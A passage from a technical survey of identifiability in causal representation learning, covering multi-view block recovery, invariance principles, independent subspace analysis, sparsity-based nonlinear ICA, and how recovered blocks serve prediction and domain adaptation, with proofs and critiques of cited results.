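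If factor 3 is independent of factors 1 and 2, the complement rule isolates it, because removing {1, 2} from {1, 2, 3} leaves only one factor. The rule isolates factors 4, 5 and 6 under the same condition, even if they depend on one another. Factors 1 and 2 cannot be separated in this set-up, because any invertible function of the pair could replace the pair and all four mixing functions could undo the change. Even if factors 1 and 2 were independent, they could be recovered only up to a rotation if both were Gaussian.

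### Tests on numbers, images and captions

Yao and colleagues simulated this example with Gaussian factors and a random three-layer network as each view's mixing function. When the factors were independent, the representation learned from each set of views predicted the shared factors with R² close to 1 and the others with R² close to 0.

In a second simulation the factors depended on one another, so even a perfect encoder's output would partly predict style. Predicting factors 3 to 6 from the true values of factors 1 and 2 gave R² values of 0.32, 0.65, 0.58 and 0.71. The block learned from all four views gave very similar values. This is better evidence that the block was recovered than a high content score alone, because an encoder that had stored extra style would have exceeded these values.

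They also report a mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each learned number with one true factor, and suggest that its high values indicate more than block recovery. When the factors were independent, the coefficient was 0.79 for the two common to all four views. But any rotation of two independent Gaussian factors gives at least 0.71, so this value is not evidence that the encoder separated them.

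The first image experiments used pairs of images that differed in a random subset of factors. Yao and colleagues compared their method with Ada-GVAE, a variational autoencoder that averages the parts of its code that the two images appear to share. They measured DCI disentanglement, which is 1 if each learned number helps to predict only one factor. On MPI-3D, a set of photographs of real objects, their method scored 0.42 and Ada-GVAE scored 0.11. On 3DIdent, a set of rendered teapots, the scores were 0.30 and 0.09. Yao and colleagues suspect that their method benefits from not having to reconstruct images. All four scores are far from 1, although both methods come with a guarantee of recovery.

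Experiments with three views of the rendered scenes in Causal3DIdent gave similar results. When only hues differed between the images, the encoders predicted the object's class perfectly, but they predicted the three rotation angles with an R² of only 0.25 to 0.27, although rotation was content. Yao and colleagues note that the views did not match exactly, because they drew new factor values and then took the closest image in a finite dataset. Factors that should have stayed fixed therefore often shifted slightly, and training an encoder to agree across views favors discarding such factors.

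The image-text experiment used an image, a second image with some factors changed, and a caption for the first image. One training run reproduced both von Kügelgen and colleagues' results for pairs of images and Daunhawer and colleagues' results for images and captions. However, training used the true assignment of outputs to shared blocks, so the experiment tests the use of a single encoder per view but not the search for selectors.

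In the last simulation, the class labels were functions of the shared factors, and a classifier on the learned representation reached 99% accuracy within 1,000 training steps, even though the factors depended on one another.

### Other kinds of invariance

Shared factors have the same value in every view, but other properties can also be invariant. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao and colleagues prove that any known invariance can identify the block it covers. The table lists the main kinds of invariance.

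| What stays the same | Data | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Several views of the same scene | Factors that the views share |
| Distribution | Data from before and after an experiment changes one factor | Factors that the changed factor does not influence |
| Transitions from one time step to the next | Sequences in which actions alter some factors | Factors that the action leaves alone |
| Factors relevant to a label | Several prediction tasks with the same inputs | Factors that the tasks have in common |
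| Error of the best predictor | Several domains with the same prediction task | Factors that determine the label |

The method requires knowing which datasets or observations share the invariance and, in the basic theorem, how many factors the invariance covers, but not which factors those are. With several invariances, it applies a separate selector for each and recovers several blocks at once.

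The guarantee holds if the encoder is sufficient, meaning that it keeps the information in the block, and if the invariance breaks whenever a learned output depends on a factor outside the block. A weak invariance violates the second condition. Suppose we know only that the object is on the same side of the centre line in two photographs, so z1 has the same sign in both. The output z1·exp(z3) always has the same sign as z1, so it satisfies this invariance even though it also depends on hue (z3).

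Yao and colleagues state sufficiency as a requirement that the selected outputs hold all the information about the true block. Taken literally, this would be enough to recover the block without any invariance, because a smooth learned block of the right size that determines the true block cannot depend on anything else, by the reasoning used for subspace identifiability. But the learner cannot check this requirement, because the true block is hidden. It can check that the whole encoder loses no information, for example by reconstructing the observations.

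1. The selected outputs satisfy the invariance, so by the second condition they depend only on the factors in the block.
2. In the Jacobian of h, the rows of the selected outputs are therefore zero outside the block's columns.
3. The whole encoder is invertible, so these rows are linearly independent, and the square matrix that remains in the block's columns is invertible.

The selected outputs are thus an invertible function of the block near every point, and everywhere if the encoder's outputs cover all of n-dimensional space. The proof is short because the second condition assumes what is usually hardest to prove. For paired views, most of the assumptions about how style varies were needed to show that the outputs cannot depend on style, and each new kind of invariance needs its own such argument.

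Yao and colleagues present 30 earlier results as special cases of their framework. Four of these are methods for prediction across domains that came with no identifiability theorem, and the framework offers a possible explanation for them. The framework does not cover theorems that rely on sparse connections between factors, or proofs from nonlinear ICA that use an observed auxiliary variable, such as a time index, to make the factors' distribution vary.

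An invariance need not come from a real causal process. To test this, Yao and colleagues simulated a chain in which z1 causes z2 and z2 causes z3, and then applied an artificial change called a "nintervention". It gives z2 a new distribution unrelated to z1, while z3 still depends on the old value of z2. The joint distribution of z1 and z3 stays the same, although no physical experiment works like this. They trained an autoencoder with a penalty on any difference in the distribution of two chosen outputs between the original and altered data. These outputs predicted z1 and z3 with R² values of 0.86 and 0.87, and z2 with only 0.07. The simulation was an easy case in one respect, since z1 had almost no effect on z2 even before the change. They also applied the principle to videos of ants to estimate the effect of a treatment.

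### Factors that no invariance covers

Factors outside every recovered block can mix with those inside. Yao and colleagues prove this with a counterexample in two dimensions. Suppose that the invariance covers z1 but not z2, and let x = f(z1, z2). Define a second model with factors and mixing function

z′ = (z1, z1 + z2), f′(a, b) = f(a, b − a).

Then f′(z′) = f(z1, z2) = x, so both models generate the same observations. They also share the first factor, so every invariance of z1 holds in both. An encoder that inverts f′ therefore meets both conditions of the theorem and recovers z1, but its second output is z1 + z2. We cannot tell which model is true from this set-up's data, however much we collect.

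The same map is a problem for Yao and colleagues' new result on interventions, which are experiments that change how one factor depends on its causes. They conclude from their framework that one intervention on each factor recovers every factor separately if the learner knows the causal order, even if the factor still depends on its causes after the intervention.

When a factor z1 causes a factor z2, an intervention on z2 leaves the distribution of z1 unchanged, and this invariance can be used to recover z1. To recover z2, the proposed condition uses the derivative of log p(z1, z2) with respect to z2. An intervention on z1 does not affect this derivative, because it changes only p(z1), which does not contain z2. But the encoder (z1, z1 + z2) has the same property, because an intervention on z1 also leaves the density of its second output given its first unchanged. In this encoder's outputs,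 an intervention on z2 becomes an intervention on z1 + z2. The condition therefore cannot distinguish z2 from z1 + z2, so z2 cannot be recovered without further assumptions.

The two conditions given earlier, an invertible encoder and independence between the covered and uncovered factors, do not exclude the map (z1, z1 + z2). The second output of this map contains information about z1 even if z1 and z2 are independent. Yao and colleagues argue that the two conditions are sufficient, but their proof assumes that the remaining outputs contain no information about the covered block. The learner must therefore also make its remaining outputs independent of the recovered block. This requirement excludes z1 + z2 and, by the argument about ranks, recovers a single uncovered factor up to an invertible function.

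When two or more factors are uncovered, rotations that depend on the recovered block are still possible, as in the complement rule. Another view can rule them out. If hue is the recovered block and position is uncovered, adding pictures from the greyscale camera makes position the content they share with the colour photographs, so no independence assumption is needed.

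## When can blocks be recovered without paired views?

Many datasets contain only one view of each sample. A learner can still recover blocks from them if the mixing is linear and the blocks are statistically independent. It can also recover blocks under nonlinear mixing if each observed variable, action, task or class involves only some of the factors.

### Independent subspace analysis

ICA assumes that all the factors are independent, whereas independent subspace analysis assumes only that blocks of factors are independent and allows any dependence within a block. *Multidimensional independent component analysis* (Cardoso, 1998) introduced the idea and applied it to heart recordings from a pregnant woman, with a two-dimensional block for the mother's heartbeat and a one-dimensional block for the foetus's.

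The model is x = Az, where A is an unknown invertible matrix. The learner looks for a matrix W that splits Wx into independent blocks. Putting everything in one block trivially satisfies this requirement, and there can also be more than one way to split the factors. If four factors are all independent, the blocks could be {z1, z2} and {z3, z4}, or {z1, z3} and {z2, z4}.

*Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (Theis, 2006) requires each block to be irreducible, meaning that no invertible matrix turns it into two independent parts. The pair (z1 + z2, z2) is reducible if z1 and z2 are independent, even though its entries are dependent. An object's position is irreducible if it is uniformly distributed over a disc, because two independent coordinates would fill a rectangle and no linear map turns a disc into a rectangle.

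By Theis's theorem, if x has finite covariance and no Gaussian independent component, its decomposition into irreducible blocks is unique up to the order of blocks of equal size and an invertible matrix within each block. This is block-affine recovery, and the data also determine the block sizes. *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012) bases an algorithm on a proof of uniqueness.

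A fact behind linear ICA explains both conditions. If two linear combinations of independent variables are independent, any variable that enters both must be Gaussian. A non-Gaussian factor therefore cannot contribute to two learned blocks. A larger block could still contribute one part to the first learned block and another part to the second, but only if the two parts were independent, and irreducibility rules that out. Gaussian factors can be mixed across learned blocks, because we can rotate two of them without creating dependence. Theis's more general theorem groups all the Gaussian factors into one block and recovers that block too.

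The invertible matrix within a block becomes a rotation or reflection if we first whiten the data, transforming them linearly so that their covariance matrix is the identity. Rotations and reflections preserve the length of a block's vector of coordinates, so the data determine this length but not the coordinates themselves. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, learned blocks from natural images by making these lengths as independent as possible across blocks. The resulting features responded to a pattern regardless of its phase or small shifts in its position, much like the complex cells of the visual cortex.

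### Ordinary ICA followed by grouping

Theis ran three ICA algorithms on mixtures of a two-dimensional irreducible block and a single factor. None recovered the mixing matrix in any of 100 runs, as expected, since the data violate ICA's assumptions. But two of the three separated the blocks, up to the order of their outputs. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz proved in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* that ICA separates certain kinds of block in this way.

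After whitening, ICA looks for the orthogonal matrix that minimises the sum of the entropies H(y1) + … + H(yn) of the single outputs. Independent subspace analysis minimises the sum of the joint entropies of the blocks. The theorem requires the coordinates u1, …, uL of each true block to satisfy

H(w1u1 + … + wLuL) ≥ w1²H(u1) + … + wL²H(uL)

for all weights whose squares add up to 1. The proof has three steps.

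1. Each output yᵢ is a weighted sum of all the true coordinates, with squared weights that add up to 1. Group the terms by block. Since the blocks are independent, a standard result on sums of independent variables, the entropy power inequality, gives the same kind of lower bound across blocks. If y1 = 0.6·z1 + 0.8·z3 and the two factors come from different blocks, H(y1) is at least 0.36·H(z1) + 0.64·H(z3).
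2. Within each block, apply the assumed inequality. H(yᵢ) is then at least the weighted average of the entropies of all the true coordinates.
3. Add up the bounds for all outputs. The squared weights on each true coordinate also add up to 1, because the matrix is orthogonal, so H(y1) + … + H(yn) is at least H(z1) + … + H(zn).

The true coordinates are a solution of the ICA problem because no set of outputs achieves a better objective value. The remaining step is to sort the outputs into groups.

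Blocks whose density depends only on the distance from the centre satisfy the condition with equality, as do their stretched, elliptical versions. A two-dimensional block also satisfies the condition if its density is unchanged by a 90-degree rotation, or if its two coordinates depend on each other only weakly in a certain technical sense. The condition fails for a two-dimensional block concentrated near three thin lines that cross at 60 degrees. The directions of lowest entropy are perpendicular to the lines, and no two of them are perpendicular to each other, so no choice of axes meets the condition. *Separation theorem for independent subspace analysis and its consequences* (Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, 2012), a later paper by the same team, still calls the general principle a conjecture.

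In practice, the grouping step falls short of the theory. Theis grouped factors using fourth-order cumulants, which measure dependence beyond covariance and are zero between independent blocks. In a test with 10,000 samples and ten factors in blocks of sizes 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, the algorithm estimated the mixing matrix well but split one of the two-dimensional blocks into two single factors. The result depended heavily on the threshold below which a cumulant counted as zero. *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'* (Szabó and Lőrincz, 2007) proposed a grouping procedure that does not need the block sizes or a search over all possible groupings.

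Some dependent factors can even be recovered one by one. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) replaces independence with pairwise mean independence, which means that knowing one factor does not change the expected value of another. Two sources that grow louder and quieter together can satisfy this. The paper proves that the mixing matrix is then determined up to order and scale for "sufficiently general" factors. The qualification is needed because the coordinates of a point spread uniformly over a disc are pairwise mean independent, but rotating the disc leaves their distribution unchanged, so the original axes cannot be recovered. The theorem excludes this case by requiring, for example, that the factors' fourth-order cumulants all differ, since those of the disc's two coordinates are equal. If even one pair of factors lacks mean independence in one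 direction, no single higher-order cumulant determines the matrix in general.

Researchers can check the independence assumption after fitting by testing whether the learned blocks are independent. Linear mixing is a stronger restriction. It is reasonable for electrodes and microphones, which record sums of signals, but the pixels of a photograph are not a linear function of an object's position. Under nonlinear mixing, no multidimensional block with a density is irreducible, because Darmois's construction splits it into independent scalar variables.

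### Sparse influence on the observed variables

*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that Darmois's solutions can be excluded by requiring the columns of the Jacobian of f to be perpendicular. Another restriction requires many of the Jacobian's entries to be zero. Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, assume that for every factor there is a set of observed variables that have only this factor in common. Suppose three people talk in a room with three microphones. Microphone 1 picks up speakers 1 and 2, microphone 2 picks up speakers 1 and 3, and microphone 3 picks up speakers 2 and 3. Microphones 1 and 2 then have only speaker 1 in common, microphones 1 and 3 have only speaker 2, and microphones 2 and 3 have only speaker 3. The microphones may distort and combine the voices in any smooth way that loses no information.

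Let f̂ be the learned mixing function and ẑ the learned factors, so that f̂(ẑ) = f(z). By the chain rule, the Jacobian of f̂ is the Jacobian of f times the matrix T with entries ∂zj/∂ẑk. Among the models that fit the data, the learner picks one whose Jacobian has the fewest non-zero entries.

1. Suppose that xᵢ depends on zj and that zj depends on ẑk. Then xᵢ depends on ẑk, unless the effects of several factors cancel. Zheng and Zhang exclude such cancellation by assumption.
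2. Since T is invertible, we can number the learned factors so that each zj depends on ẑj. By Step 1, xᵢ depends on ẑj whenever it depends on zj. The learned Jacobian therefore has at least as many non-zero entries as the true one.
3. The sparsity penalty allows no more than that, so the two Jacobians have the same pattern of zeros.
4. If zj also depends on another learned factor ẑk, every observed variable that depends on zj depends on ẑk and hence, by Step 3, on zk. The condition on shared factors rules this out, so zj is a function of ẑj alone.

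Step 4 leads to the same rule as the theorem on several views: one factor can mix with another only if every observed variable that contains the first also contains the second. Factors that fail the condition can still be recovered in blocks. Suppose every microphone picks up speaker 3, but only microphone 1 picks up speaker 1 and only microphone 2 picks up speaker 2. No set of microphones singles out speaker 1 or speaker 2. By the argument above, the learner still recovers speaker 3 alone, speakers 1 and 3 as a block, and speakers 2 and 3 as a block.

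Zheng and Zhang instead handle such sources with an observed auxiliary variable. If the distribution of the loud source changes with the time of day while those of the other speakers stay the same, the condition has to hold only among the other speakers. The theorem recovers the stable factors one by one, provided they are independent, and the changing factors as one block, even if they depend on one another. With n_D changing factors, this takes n_D + 1 values of the auxiliary variable that affect the distribution in sufficiently different ways. If the changing factors form several blocks that are independent given the auxiliary variable, 2n_D + 1 values are enough to recover each block, which gives a nonlinear version of independent subspace analysis.

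The assumption in Step 1 is the weak point. Zheng and Zhang call it mild, and *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) compares it to faithfulness, the causal discovery assumption that rules out variables being independent only because effects happen to cancel. But a learned model can make effects cancel at every point. With three microphones, the true model has six dependencies, and so does Darmois's solution. Its first learned factor is the rank of x1, so x1 depends on ẑ1 alone, x2 on ẑ1 and ẑ2, and x3 on all three. When ẑ2 changes, z1 and z2 both change, but their effects on x1 cancel exactly. The theorem excludes this solution by assumption, but a learner that counts non-zero entries could still return it.

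Extra observed variables help here. With six microphones, two for each pair of speakers, the true model has 12 dependencies, while Darmois's solution, built from three of the microphones, has 15. Extra variables also make the condition on shared factors easier to meet. Zheng and Zhang drew 50 random patterns of influence for each setting, with each dependency present half the time. The condition rarely held for every factor when there were as many observed variables as factors, but it almost always held when there were many more. For a given ordered pair of factors, the chance that no observed variable depends on the first but not the second is (3/4)^m with m variables. Ten factors form 90 such pairs, so the expected number of failing pairs is about five with ten variables and 0.3 with twenty.

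Zheng and Zhang infer that the condition is likely to hold for photographs, which have millions of pixels and few factors, but pixels are not random draws. If a moving object can reach any pixel, every pixel depends on both its position and its hue, and more pixels do not help. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) considers a sparse Jacobian justifiable for images composed of separate objects but warns that it can fail elsewhere. Another way to recover blocks is to assume that an image is a sum of one image per object. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) combines sparsity with changes in the factors' distribution so that each assumption can be weaker.

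In Zheng and Zhang's simulations, which had twice as many observed variables as factors, the learned factors correlated more strongly with the true ones when the conditions held than when they did not. For images of triangles and handwritten digits, Zheng and Zhang judged by eye which property each learned factor changed, such as height or line thickness. This shows that the factors are interpretable, but it cannot test the theorem.

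### Sparse effects of actions

Actions can take the place of microphones. In the setting of *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, factors change over time, and each observed action directly influences only some of them. Let p(z | a) be the density of the current factors given the past and the action a. Changing variables from z to ẑ multiplies the density by |det T|, which does not depend on the action. If we take logarithms and differentiate once with respect to ẑk and once with respect to the action aℓ, this term drops out:

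∂² log p̂ / ∂ẑk ∂aℓ = Σj (∂zj/∂ẑk) · ∂² log p / ∂zj ∂aℓ.

The factors are independent given the past and the actions, so the last derivative is zero unless action ℓ influences zj. If zj depends on ẑk, any action that influences zj also influences ẑk, unless the effects cancel. Each unnecessary mixture adds an arrow to the learned graph of influences, so penalizing arrows removes these mixtures.

Suppose one action pushes the object diagonally, which changes both position coordinates, and another repaints it. The learner then recovers position as a block and hue by itself. If repainting is the only action, the learner still recovers hue, but the learned position may depend on hue, for instance through a rotation by an angle equal to the hue. The same reasoning works with past factors in place of actions if each factor depends on only a few factors at the previous step.

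How plausible this is depends on the actions. A robot's controls often move one object at a time, and an experimenter can choose actions that have narrow effects. A drug that alters most processes in a cell gives much less information. The assumption that factors do not influence one another within a time step also fails if the recording is slow compared with the process.

### Which factors a task needs

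Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, use tasks in a similar way. They consider a sequence of observations x_t = f_t(z_t), such as the frames of a video. Each state z_t influences an action, and several actions together produce the outcome of a task. Tasks may overlap, stop and resume. The method first finds which time steps belong to which task, and then which factors within a step matter for that task.

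The first stage uses the fact that knowing an effect makes its causes dependent. If a soup is salty and nobody salted it at step 4, someone probably did at step 8. Zheng, Feng and colleagues divide the sequence into segments of at least two steps and test pairs of segments. To find out whether steps 3–4 and steps 7–8 both serve task g, they test whether z4 and z8 are dependent given z3, z5, z7, z9 and g. Conditioning on the neighbouring states blocks any influence that travels through time. Other tasks create no dependence, because the test does not condition on their outcomes. Zheng, Feng and colleagues prove that z4 and z8 are dependent in this test if and only if both segments serve the task. Since each f_t is invertible, the test gives the same result on the observations as on the hidden states.

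The proof assumes faithfulness, and every task must appear in at least two segments. The test needs the value of the task variable g, although the paper describes the result as fully unsupervised. If the tasks are unknown, Zheng, Feng and colleagues suggest inferring them from the data or starting with a large pool of candidates.

They tested the first stage on simulated sequences of 8 to 20 steps with 2 to 10 tasks, using 10,000 samples and linear relations with Gaussian noise. It was more accurate than three alternatives, including canonical correlation analysis, but its accuracy fell as the number of steps or tasks grew. They also labelled frames of sports videos by behaviour. Tests on learned states did better than the same tests on observed image features. In theory the two should agree, so the gap probably reflects the difficulty of estimating conditional dependence among many variables.

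In the second stage, the task outcome is g = u(z), ignoring noise and other influences. The learner penalises the number of learned factors each task depends on. The four steps of the sparsity argument then apply with tasks in place of microphones. If a task uses position but not hue, z1 and z2 can depend only on ẑ1 and ẑ2, so the learner recovers position as a block. If no task uses hue, it can mix with anything. Without the penalty, the theorem guarantees only that each task depends on at least as many factors in the learned model as in the true one.

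The assumption about cancellation matters even more here, because the factors may follow any distribution. Suppose that g = z1 + z2². The learner can use the representation

ẑ = (z1 + z2², z2, z3),

in which the task depends only on ẑ1. This model is sparser than the true one, so the penalty favours it, but its single task-relevant number does not determine the position. The theorem avoids this case only by assuming that no such cancellation occurs. The assumption is more plausible if the effect of position on the outcome varies with other things, such as the actions at other steps, because one number then cannot summarise the position.

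In simulations where a fifth of the factors mattered for the task, the learned block predicted the relevant factors well and the others poorly. Zheng, Feng and colleagues also generated pictures of cats and learned to edit whether the cats wore glasses, a hat or a tie. Each edit changed mainly the intended attribute when they used the penalty, but also changed features such as colour when they left it out. The team judged these results by eye because the true factors behind the pictures are unknown.

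### Differences between classes

Class labels can also separate factors if classes differ in which factors they involve. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, call the factors concepts. In their example, pictures of sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and pictures of turtles involve "ocean" and "shell". Lighting does not depend on the class.

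The learner penalises the number of links between classes and concepts. A learned concept ẑk can then depend on a true concept zj only if every class that involves zj also involves zk. Otherwise, some class would influence ẑk through zj and add a link that the true model lacks. This guarantee holds for any two classes, regardless of the others. For example, the learned versions of the concepts found only in sharks do not depend on "ocean" or "shell", and the learned version of "shell" does not depend on any shark concept.

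With only these two classes, "predator" and "sleek body" can still mix with each other, and the learned "ocean" can contain any of the other concepts, since every class that involves one of them also involves "ocean". Adding tortoises, which have a shell but live on land, stops "shell" from mixing into the learned "ocean". Recovering every class-dependent concept separately requires that, for each pair of concepts, one class involves the first without the second and another involves the second without the first. Zheng, Xie and Zhang call this structural diversity. Six classes could satisfy it for 20 concepts if each concept belonged to a different set of three classes. A common alternative condition requires 2n + 1 classes for n concepts, which would be 41 here.

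If the data also vary enough between classes, the theorem implies that concepts that do not depend on the class, such as lighting, can be recovered as one block. Separating these concepts from one another requires a further sparsity condition on how they influence the pixels. The pattern of links between classes and concepts is identifiable even without structural diversity, for the same reason as in Step 3 of the argument about microphones.

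A researcher who knows the classes well can often judge whether structural diversity is plausible. Zheng, Xie and Zhang give dog breeds as a case where it fails, if all breeds share features such as barking and fur. Two other assumptions need more care. The proof differentiates the concepts with respect to the class variables, although labels are usually binary. It also assumes that concepts are independent within a class. Sleeve length and torso length would then be unrelated among pullovers, but larger pullovers have both longer sleeves and longer torsos. Testing whether the learned concepts are independent within each class would reveal some violations.

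In simulations by Zheng, Xie and Zhang, the learned concepts correlated more strongly with the true ones when the structural conditions held. In clothing images, some learned concepts seemed to control sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width, which are likely to be correlated. In photographs of faces, some concepts remained entangled, which the researchers attribute to the overlap between classes.

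## When is a recovered block enough for prediction?

Suppose that a label y depends on a photograph x only through a block c of its factors, so that p(y | x) = p(y | c). If y records whether the object is in the right half of the frame, for example, c is the object's position. A method that recovers this block outputs ĉ = h(c), where h now stands for the map from the true block to the learned one. All we know about h is that it is invertible. For predicting y, ĉ is as good as c in three respects:

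1. The label has the same conditional distribution. Since c determines ĉ and ĉ determines c, fixing one fixes the other, and p(y | ĉ = h(c)) = p(y | c).
2. The lowest achievable error is the same under any loss function. Every predictor q(c) has a counterpart q(h⁻¹(ĉ)) that gives the same output for every photograph, and every predictor r(ĉ) has the counterpart r(h(c)).
3. The mutual information with the label, which measures how much a variable reveals about y, is the same. Applying a function to a variable cannot increase this information. Since ĉ is a function of c, I(y; ĉ) ≤ I(y; c), and since c is a function of ĉ, the reverse also holds.

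The argument uses only half of what block recovery guarantees, namely that ĉ contains all the information about c. The best predictor from ĉ is just as good if ĉ also contains hue. The photograph determines c, so no predictor that uses an encoder's output can beat the best predictor from the pixels. Isolating a block helps only if labelled examples are scarce or if the other factors will behave differently when the predictor is used than they did in training.

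### What the result leaves out

The equivalence compares the best possible predictors, with unlimited data and no limit on their complexity. It leaves out four things that matter in practice:

- Ease of learning. The map h can turn a simple rule into a complicated one that takes many more examples to learn.
- Linear readout. A label that is a linear function of c need not be a linear function of ĉ. If h is affine, it is, because w·c = w·A⁻¹(ĉ − b) when ĉ = Ac + b.
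- Data outside the training range. Labelled examples determine the rule only at values of ĉ that occur in training. A straight line fitted in c can be extended, but the same rule may be curved in ĉ, and the curve's continuation is unknown.
- Useful style. The premise may be false. If hue helps to predict the label even when position is known, an encoder that discards hue loses exactly I(y; s | c), the information that style s adds to content c.

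### A linear probe on two rings

Researchers often test a representation by freezing it and training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its outputs. A linear probe can perform badly even when the block is perfectly recovered. Suppose c is two-dimensional, with half the points spread evenly around a ring of radius 1 and half around a ring of radius 2. If the label is the sign of c1, a linear probe on c gets every label right.

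Let h rotate each point by the angle π|c|². On the inner ring, where |c|² = 1, this is a half turn that sends (c1, c2) to (−c1, −c2). On the outer ring, where |c|² = 4, it is two full turns, which leave every point where it was. The map is smooth, and it is invertible because it preserves |c|, so we can compute the angle from the output and undo the rotation. In the learned block, the label is the sign of ĉ1 on the outer ring and the sign of −ĉ1 on the inner ring.

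A probe without an intercept predicts the sign of a weighted sum of ĉ1 and ĉ2. It gets the same share of the outer ring right as it gets wrong on the inner ring, so its accuracy is exactly one half. An intercept lets the dividing line move away from the centre. The best line is ĉ1 = 1, which touches the inner ring. To its right lies a third of the outer ring, where every label is positive. The probe predicts positive there and negative elsewhere, so it gets five sixths of the outer ring right but only half of the inner ring, for an overall accuracy of two thirds.

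A nonlinear probe can get every label right, for instance by predicting the sign of ĉ1·(|ĉ|² − 2.5). The linear probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the encoder lost information.

The same map shows how h can make learning harder. If the points filled the whole disc of radius 2, the straight boundary between the classes would become two spiral arms, each making two full turns. If the angle were 10π|c|², each arm would make twenty turns, and a learner would need examples from many thin bands to find the boundary.

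### Adapting to a domain without labels

Block recovery is more useful for prediction when the data distribution changes. In multi-source domain adaptation, a learner has labelled examples from several source domains and only unlabelled ones from a target domain. The target data determine p(x) but are compatible with infinitely many joint distributions of x and y, so every method has to assume something about what stays the same. A common approach trains an encoder whose outputs have the same distribution in every domain, and trains one classifier on those outputs. This discards any factor whose distribution changes between domains, even if it helps to predict the label.

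In *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022) keep the factors whose distribution changes across domains. Their model has a block c, whose distribution is the same in every domain, and a changing block s. Each factor in s is a domain-dependent monotonic function of an underlying factor s̃, whose distribution does not change. The label depends on c and s̃.

Suppose that the domains are cameras that record colour differently, and the label is whether a fruit is ripe. The recorded hue s depends on the camera, but the fruit's own hue s̃ does not. If every camera preserves the order of hues, a fruit's rank among the hues from its own camera reveals s̃ up to an increasing function. The learner can therefore train a classifier on c and the rank, and apply it to a new camera's photographs. Formally,

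p(x, y | target) = ∫∫ p(x, c, s̃ | target) · p(y | c, s̃) dc ds̃,

where the first factor comes from the unlabelled target data and the second from the labelled sources. Because the encoder is the same for all domains, so is the map h, and the equivalence for invertible maps lets the learner use the recovered factors in place of the true ones.

Since c and s̃ have the same distribution everywhere, the label must too. The ranks are therefore misleading if the new camera stands in an orchard with more ripe fruit.

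### How many domains recovery takes

Kong and colleagues recover the n changing factors one by one, which takes 2n + 1 domains, while Li and colleagues need only n + 1 to recover them as a block. Both assume that the factors are independent within each domain. The unlabelled target counts toward these totals because recovering the factors uses no labels.

Let qᵢ(zᵢ, u) be the log density of factor zᵢ in domain u, and let T be the matrix with entries Tᵢⱼ = ∂zᵢ/∂ẑⱼ. The derivation for a block has four steps.

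1. The true and learned models give photographs the same distribution in every domain. Changing variables from z to ẑ turns this into

   Σᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ, u) + log |det T| = Σᵢ q̂ᵢ(ẑᵢ, u).

2. Differentiate with respect to a learned invariant factor ẑⱼ:

   Σᵢ (∂qᵢ/∂zᵢ) · Tᵢⱼ + ∂ log |det T| / ∂ẑⱼ = ∂q̂ⱼ/∂ẑⱼ.

3. Write this equation for domain u_k and subtract the one for a reference domain u₀. The determinant cancels because T does not depend on the domain. The right-hand side cancels because the learned invariant factors have the same distribution in every domain, and the true invariant factors drop out of the sum for the same reason. Over the n changing factors, this leaves

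   Σᵢ [∂qᵢ(zᵢ, u_k)/∂zᵢ − ∂qᵢ(zᵢ, u₀)/∂zᵢ] · Tᵢⱼ = 0.

4. With n domains besides the reference, there are n such equations for the n unknowns T₁ⱼ, …, Tₙⱼ. If the domains differ enough that the equations are linearly independent, every unknown is zero.

So no true changing factor depends on a learned invariant factor. This is subspace identifiability. If the learned changing block also has n numbers, the result is block recovery.

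When only hue changes, and it is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean μ_u, the bracket in Step 3 equals μ_k − μ₀, so two domains with different average hues are enough. With two changing factors, three domains are enough unless the factors' means shift in a fixed proportion. For example, if both factors have variance 1 and the mean of z2 always shifts by twice as much as the mean of z1, then 2z1 − z2 has the same distribution in every domain, and the learner can wrongly treat it as an invariant factor.

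Element-wise recovery requires more domains because Kong and colleagues have to differentiate the equation in Step 1 twice, with respect to two different learned factors. Each changing factor then contributes two unknowns, a product of two first derivatives and a mixed second derivative, for a total of 2n.

### The invariant block is harder

Even with the zeros in T, the learned invariant block could still depend on the changing factors. To rule this out, both papers assume that the domains vary enough in a second sense. Any set of factor values that has positive probability and whose definition involves the changing factors must have a different probability in at least two domains. Kong and colleagues argue that this condition is very unlikely to fail when there are many different domains.

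In their model, however, such a set always exists. Suppose position is invariant and hue changes across domains. One such set contains the photographs in which the object is right of its median position and hue is positive, together with those in which it is left of the median and hue is not positive. Because position is independent of hue within each domain, this set has probability one half in every domain, no matter how hue changes. The condition therefore fails for any number of domains.

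The conclusion can also fail because of the rotation from the discussion of partial recovery. If the two position factors are standard Gaussians, an encoder that outputs the hue, along with the position rotated by an angle equal to the hue, fits every domain perfectly. Suppose the label is whether the object is on the right, and hue is near 0 in the source domains but near π in the target. The rotation barely changes position in the sources but reverses it in the target, so a classifier trained on the learned position gets nearly every target label wrong. This cannot happen with only one invariant factor, because the factor is then recovered, by the argument about ranks.

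Training does not necessarily find these bad solutions. Kong and colleagues simulated two invariant and two changing Gaussian factors. With nine domains, the changing factors had an average correlation of 0.91 with their learned counterparts, and R² for the invariant block was 0.85. With three domains, the figures were 0.67 and 0.59. Because the two invariant factors were standard Gaussians, the rotation would have fit the data equally well in both cases, so the R² of 0.85 must come from the network's tendency to learn simpler maps.

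As their formula is written, the two changing factors also have equal variances within each domain. A fixed rotation of that pair then fits equally well, so element-wise recovery is not guaranteed either. Adaptation can still succeed, because this second rotation is the same in every domain and a classifier can work with the rotated pair just as well.

### Using labels as a further source of variation

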